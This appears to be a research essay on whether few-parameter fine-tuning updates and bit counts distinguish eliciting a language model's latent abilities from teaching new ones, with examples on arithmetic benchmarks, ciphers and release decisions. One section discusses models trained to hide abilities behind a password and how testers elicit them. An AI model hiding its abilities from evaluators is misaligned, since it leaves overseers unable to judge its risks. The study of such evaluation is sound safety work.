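Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each adapter size. Recording which one they chose would add under 3 bits to the 208 bits of the 13-parameter adapter, but a receiver who has the 13 trained numbers doesn't need that information. The extra bits are necessary only if the runs differ in something frozen, such as the random matrices. Adding another 208 bits by trying different seeds would take about 4 × 10^62 runs, whereas the whole study by Kulkarni and colleagues used 2,098.

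The same choice matters more for an adapter with a single 16-bit parameter, because picking the best of 1,000 seeds could add 10 bits to the parameter's 16.

The formula also assumes that the trainer fixed the list in advance. In Bayesian optimisation, each new trial depends on the scores of earlier ones, so the winning trial's position in the sequence is not enough to reconstruct it. But Kulkarni and colleagues used this kind of search only to set the trained numbers, whose stored size already limits what the search could add. Zhang and colleagues' directions have no such limit, because they came from full training runs in which every step depended on the task's answers.

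Picking the best run can still exaggerate the benefit of training, for a reason unrelated to bits. Suppose seven runs all have a true accuracy of 90%, and the trainer tests each on a different random set of 1,000 problems. By luck alone, the best of the seven scores will be about 1.3 percentage points too high on average. Testing all the runs on the same problems or averaging over several seeds reduces this error. The trainer can eliminate it by choosing the run on one set of problems and reporting its score on another.

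## Whether small counts separate elicitation from teaching

Suppose a trainer fixes an adapter's directions in advance, stores its parameters at a known precision, and measures a real gain on new problems. People usually infer that the base model already had the ability, because training a few parameters was enough to produce the gain. If the ability takes far more bits to specify than the update can hold, most of what it requires must have been in the base model.

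The count shows only how much information the update could hold. It is an assumption about the task that the ability requires more information than that, and for some tasks the assumption is false. Even when it is true, the base model may have had the components of the ability without having the ability itself.

### A new phone number

A random ten-digit phone number contains log₂(10¹⁰) = 33.2 bits. Suppose someone gets a new number after a model's pretraining has ended, and a trainer fine-tunes the model to give that number when asked. Three 16-bit parameters have enough bits to store it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured a capacity of 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge, and at that rate the number would take about 17 parameters.

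A budget large enough for the 208 bits of the 13-parameter adapter would therefore count the phone number as elicited. Yet fine-tuning added this small piece of information, since nothing in the base model linked the number to its owner. The base model could write any ten digits, but by guessing it would have produced the right ones about once in ten billion attempts.

An ability can depend on a short fact, even if the fact is not itself an ability. A model that writes good control software for a machine still cannot operate the machine without its access code, which may be no longer than a phone number.

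A better reply is to compare the count with how much information the task would take without the model. Storing the phone number takes about 33 bits with or without a base model, so the model contributes almost nothing except interpreting the question. No known program nearly that short solves school arithmetic problems from scratch.

A tester can approximate this comparison by training the same adapter on a network with random weights. Tan and colleagues found that such a network can store random tokens about as well as a pretrained one, so either should be able to store a phone number. But none of the programs Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried made a random network solve school arithmetic problems. A small count is evidence about the base model only if the same count is not enough for a network that lacks what the base model is supposed to have.

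A randomly initialized network is a weak control, though, because it has not learned English either. If a small adapter works on the pretrained model and fails on the random one, the pretrained model may have contributed only its ability to read the question. A better control would be a network with similar general knowledge that lacks the ability being tested.

### A table and its key

In the phone-number case the update plainly supplies something. Encryption makes a harder case. Take a million yes-or-no questions and write their answers as a list of bits. Scramble the list with a cipher that has a 128-bit key, and build a network that stores the scrambled list together with the procedure for unscrambling it. Its answer to question i is

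answer(i) = c_i ⊕ s_i(k),

where c_i is the scrambled bit, s_i(k) is the i-th bit of a random-looking stream that the cipher generates from the key k, and ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Eight 16-bit weights hold the key. While they hold a wrong key, the network scores 50%. With the right key it scores 100%.

Those who say that the key reveals an ability can argue that the answers are already in the network. A 128-bit key is too short to hold a million answers, so whoever built the network must have worked them out beforehand. The right key can also be identified in principle. Someone who knew 200 of the answers could try every key, and the chance that any wrong one would reproduce all 200 is about 1 in 2⁷².

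One could argue that the key supplies the ability because nobody could carry out this search. Trying half the keys at a billion billion per second would take about five trillion years. No prompt or feasible amount of sampling would make the network score better than chance. Li and Liu define ability by what a model can produce within practical budgets, so under their definition the ability was absent.

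If the key is instead as long as the list, with a million random bits, the scrambled list contains no information about the answers, because every possible set of answers has a key that produces it. Before the key arrives, a tester would see the same 50% as with the short key. But the count is now a million bits, and few people would say that the network already had the answers. Counting bits therefore distinguishes two networks that no feasible test of their behaviour could tell apart.

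The count doesn't measure how hard the missing bits are to find. A short key reveals an ability in the sense that the information was already in the network. But if people without the key could not have got the ability from the network, the key supplies it to them. Someone assessing a dangerous model has reason to consider both, because an ability that anyone can bring out with a day of fine-tuning is a different risk from one that needs a secret only the developer holds.

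Ordinary fine-tuning would not find the key from examples. With a good cipher, a key with one wrong bit scores no better than a key with every bit wrong, so getting closer to the right key does not improve the score. Hidden abilities in language models are probably rarely locked this well, but the case shows that a small update can exist that no practical amount of training would find.

### When a known skill needs a large update

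A large count can also mislead, because an update may need many parameters even when the model already has the underlying skill. Suppose a model can solve arithmetic problems with whole-number answers below 1,000, and a trainer wants it to give each answer as a five-letter code from a random list. Each code carries log₂(26⁵) = 23.5 bits, so the 1,000 codes carry 23,500 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the update needs nearly 12,000 trained parameters. An adapter with 13 parameters would leave the model's score close to zero on this test, although the model could do the arithmetic before training.

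The count correctly reflects the codes, which the model had to learn, but it doesn't measure the arithmetic. The tester can separate the two by putting the list of codes in the prompt or by having the grader accept ordinary numbers. Real formats are rarely this long, but house styles also contain many arbitrary choices, as did the reference summaries in Schioppa's experiment.

### Experiments that change what the model knows

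The most direct test is to give a model some relevant knowledge and see how that changes how much further training it needs. *Bits That Count* (2026) does this, using excess description length as the measure. The experiments cover arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The models include Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, named after a collection of simple children's stories.

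In one experiment, the researchers first taught a model multiplication written with an operator sign. The companion theory paper, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, reports that this turned a related task from teaching into elicitation and lowered its information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The pattern across dataset sizes also changed, from the early rise the theory predicts for teaching to the steady fall it predicts for elicitation. With randomly permuted labels, the total fell to near zero.

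This is stronger evidence than a comparison of easy and hard tasks, because the experimenters changed the model's prior knowledge while keeping the target task the same. It would be stronger still if equally long training on an unrelated skill did not have the same effect, since extra training might make a model easier to adapt for other reasons.

The evidence supports counting bits more than it supports counting parameters. The theory paper also reports how much information an adapter can absorb per trained parameter before it falls clearly behind full fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits in elicitation and more than 1 bit in teaching. Suppose that teaching a task takes 100,000 bits and eliciting it takes 1,000, in line with the finding of *Bits That Count* that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information. The smallest adapters that keep up would then be:

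| Run | Bits absorbed | Limit per parameter | Smallest adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 100,000 | 1 bit | 100,000 parameters |
| Elicitation, higher limit | 1,000 | 0.1 bits | 10,000 parameters |
| Elicitation, lower limit | 1,000 | 0.01 bits | 100,000 parameters |

The totals are invented and the limits are rounded, but the calculation shows how a hundredfold difference in information could shrink to a tenfold difference in adapter size, or to none. Elicitation may use less of each parameter's capacity. Donoway and colleagues found that adapters can be much smaller when they only have to recover half of the gap, so a parameter count might still separate elicitation from teaching at a looser target. Showing this would require the same measurement on tasks that the model had to be taught.

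A tester who tries only small datasets might also mistake teaching for elicitation. According to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, the many bits a model gains early on from learning an answer format can make the information per example fall before it rises as the dataset grows.

### Models with hidden abilities

Another way to be sure in advance that a model has an ability is to train the model to hide it. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built models that reveal an ability only when given a password, then compared ways of eliciting it without the password. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for one kind of hidden coding ability. The study didn't compare different numbers of trained parameters, so it doesn't show how small a successful update could be.

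Kane and colleagues varied the number of trained parameters, but they studied hidden tendencies, not missing abilities. A test of abilities would need pairs of models that fail equally often before fine-tuning, one because its ability is hidden and the other because it never learned the ability. Both would then be trained with adapters of many sizes. If small adapters made only the first model succeed, a small count would be good evidence of elicitation, at least for abilities hidden in that way. Abilities that pretraining left half-formed may be harder to restore than ones a developer deliberately suppressed.

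Looking inside a model gives a check that doesn't depend on fine-tuning it. *The Unembedding Bottleneck* examines why language models miscount even when the answer is a single digit. Its researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute weighted sums of a model's internal values, and could read the correct count all the way to the last layer. The fault lay in the unembedding matrix, which turns the final internal state h into a score for each possible token:

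score of digit j = w_j · h.

If w_j is perpendicular to every direction in which h encodes the count, the digit's score is the same whether h encodes a count of three or seven. A probe-guided LoRA update to this matrix restored counting accuracy by up to 80%.

Here the case for elicitation rests on the probes, not on the adapter's size. A probe is trained and may learn part of a task, but a linear probe can only weigh and add values that the model has already computed. It is still debatable whether a model that counts but cannot report the result has the "ability" to count, since it fails every counting test. But the probes show that the missing part was reporting the count, which the number of trained parameters could not have shown.

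### Small updates and large models

If small updates work by drawing on what a model already knows, they should work better in models that know more. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. Fine-tuning on only 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 elicited substantial reasoning performance from the 32-billion-parameter version. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved little or got worse at reasoning, even though they got better at predicting held-out solutions.

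A larger model also has more weights to train, so the paper reports a repeat of the test with a rank-1 adapter that has 0.03% as many trainable parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model still improved substantially. The paper concludes from this that the larger model's greater training capacity does not explain the gains and that general reasoning may be partly latent in it.

That is reasonable, but the adapter is not small in absolute terms. If the percentage refers to all the model's weights, the adapter has about 10 million parameters, enough to store about 20 million bits. The 29 solutions are probably the tighter limit. At 5,000 tokens each and about one bit per token, they would supply 145,000 bits, most of them about wording. Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn a new skill. To separate the two explanations, a tester could sample each model a thousand times per problem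 before fine-tuning. If the skill is latent, the larger model should occasionally solve the problems it solves reliably after fine-tuning.

The failures in the smaller models are weaker evidence. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the same 7-billion-parameter model, and training 13 parameters raised its average on six mathematics benchmarks by about ten points. So the model already had some ability to elicit, and training on 29 solutions in another model's style was a poor way to elicit it. A tester who had tried only those solutions might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

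Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti report another failure of this kind in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion weights with reinforcement learning for less than 24 hours on a single graphics processor. Rank-8 adapters consistently failed, while rank-256 adapters brought large gains on MATH problems and a competition exam in models with general instruction training. A rank-8 adapter in such a model can have millions of parameters, so it probably did not fail for lack of capacity. The larger adapters may have learned faster within the time limit. Models specialised in mathematics got worse, even though they presumably had more mathematical skill to elicit. Khan and colleagues attribute this decline to interference from noisy updates.

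### What changed in the mathematics experiments

The smallest updates come from mathematics, mostly from Qwen models, and the gains have several possible explanations. One is that Qwen may already have seen similar problems. Morris and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on this by Wu and colleagues, *Reasoning or Memorization?*, whose subtitle attributes unreliable results in reinforcement learning to data contamination, meaning that test problems or their answers were in the training data. If they were, a few parameters might be enough to make the model recall them.

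With contamination, we could still infer that the update elicited an existing ability, but that ability might be recalling answers rather than working them out. Either might need only a small update, so the update's size doesn't distinguish them. Excess description length doesn't either, because it measures how much predictions improved, not how the model makes them.

Learning an answer format is a different explanation, because the model might have solved the problems all along without stating the answers in a form that the grader accepts. Morris and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, and in the MATH experiments they used a template that asks for the final answer in a box. Their scores for each benchmark allow a rough check:

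| Benchmark | Untrained | 13 parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 88.2% | 91.8% | 1.04 |
| MATH, 500 problems | 64.6% | 74.6% | 1.15 |
| Minerva, science and mathematics | 25.7% | 27.1% | 1.05 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1% | 36.3% | 1.21 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0% | 54.5% | 1.82 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 16.0% | 4.8 |

If bad formatting had hidden the same share of correct answers everywhere, the ratio would be the same in every row. On the arithmetic test, it could have hidden at most about 4% of correct answers, and the same share on MATH would explain less than 3 of the 10 points gained. But formatting could fail more often on harder problems, where answers may be formulas instead of whole numbers and a long solution may run out of space before it reaches the box. The bottom two rows are also unreliable because those tests have only 40 and 30 problems.

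The gains of the Qwen model specialised in mathematics look more like a result of better formatting. Before this fine-tuning, it scored 65.5% on school arithmetic and 63.6% on the much harder MATH problems. A model that can solve the harder problems should do far better on the easy ones. Training 392 parameters raised its arithmetic score to 86.0% and its MATH score to 74.8%. Perhaps it had been giving correct arithmetic answers in the wrong form. Contamination could also explain why the starting scores were so close, if the model had memorised MATH problems and its score on them overstated its ability.

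Morris and colleagues favour longer answers as the explanation, and in their MATH runs longer answers went together with higher rewards. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* reports the same combination in the generalist models with rank-256 adapters, which quickly learned to extend their reasoning. But better reasoning may lead to longer answers, rather than the reverse. The small Qwen models learned to predict R1's solutions without solving more problems, which suggests that imitating the style of long reasoning is sometimes not enough.

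Each explanation predicts a different way of making the gain disappear, or of getting it without training:

| If the update mainly | A tester should find that |
|---|---|
| Recalls memorised answers | The gain disappears on problems written after pretraining, or on old problems with new numbers |
| Teaches a format | The gain disappears when the grader accepts a correct answer in any form, or when the prompt shows the format |
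| Lengthens solutions | The untrained model gains as much when the prompt asks for more working, and the trained one loses its advantage when both have the same length limit |
| Makes choices more consistent | Greedy decoding of the untrained model gives the same score |

The explanations can all be partly true. In Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments, the last one seemed to explain most of a related Qwen model's gain on school arithmetic. Contamination is harder to reconcile with the Llama results. Although Llama needed larger updates than Qwen, Morris and colleagues brought a Llama model to 85% on school arithmetic with 500 parameters, or one kilobyte. If Llama had not seen the problems, recalling them cannot be the general reason why such small updates work.

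A gain that survived all these tests would be better evidence of improved reasoning, but it wouldn't show whether the model could already reason that way before fine-tuning. Under the format explanation, fine-tuning does a little teaching and a little elicitation. The update teaches a convention of a few bits, and the score then reflects an arithmetic skill the model already had.

### Choosing an elicitation budget

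The logistic curve in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* has no step, so someone has to choose the cut-off between elicitation and teaching. The distinction can still be meaningful, but "elicited with 100 parameters" is a clearer claim than "elicited".

Model size is a more serious problem. Morris and colleagues found that larger models need fewer trained parameters, so under a fixed parameter budget the same gain can count as elicitation in a large model but not in a small one. That may be right, since the large model probably knows more. But a larger model also has more matrices for each shared parameter to act on, and its layers may be easier to steer for reasons unrelated to knowledge of the task.

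Setting the budget as a percentage of the model's weights would make this worse. At 0.03%, a model with 7 billion weights gets 2.1 million trained parameters and one with 32 billion gets 9.6 million, even though the larger model needs fewer.

A ratio is less arbitrary. The tester divides the bits needed to bring the base model to a given score by the bits needed to bring a control model that lacks the ability to the same score. For the phone number, the ratio is about 1, because neither model contains it. For the encrypted table, the ratio is 128 bits divided by a million, or about 0.0001. For the multiplication task in *Bits That Count*, comparing the model before and after the preliminary teaching would give such a ratio directly. The method needs a control with similar general knowledge, and there may be none for an ability that developers fear but have not yet seen. Both bit counts are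 also upper bounds, so a poor search for the control's shortest update lowers the ratio and overstates how much of the ability the base model already has.

Testers could also calibrate a cut-off on abilities they have deliberately taught, hidden or left out, and report how often it misclassifies them. If most hidden abilities take fewer than 1,000 bits and most missing ones take more than 50,000, a cut-off of 10,000 is a sensible convention for similar models and tasks. Applying it to a different kind of skill would be an extrapolation, as the phone number would fall below the cut-off and the list of five-letter codes above it.

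For some decisions, the limit on fine-tuning should reflect the resources of the people who might do it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* points out that actors with few resources may be able to elicit a latent ability, whereas teaching a new one presents a higher information barrier. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can train a million parameters almost as easily as 13, but good examples of a dangerous task may be much harder to get. A developer deciding whether to release the weights would therefore learn more by limiting training data and compute than by limiting adapter size, even if nobody can agree whether the model already had the ability.
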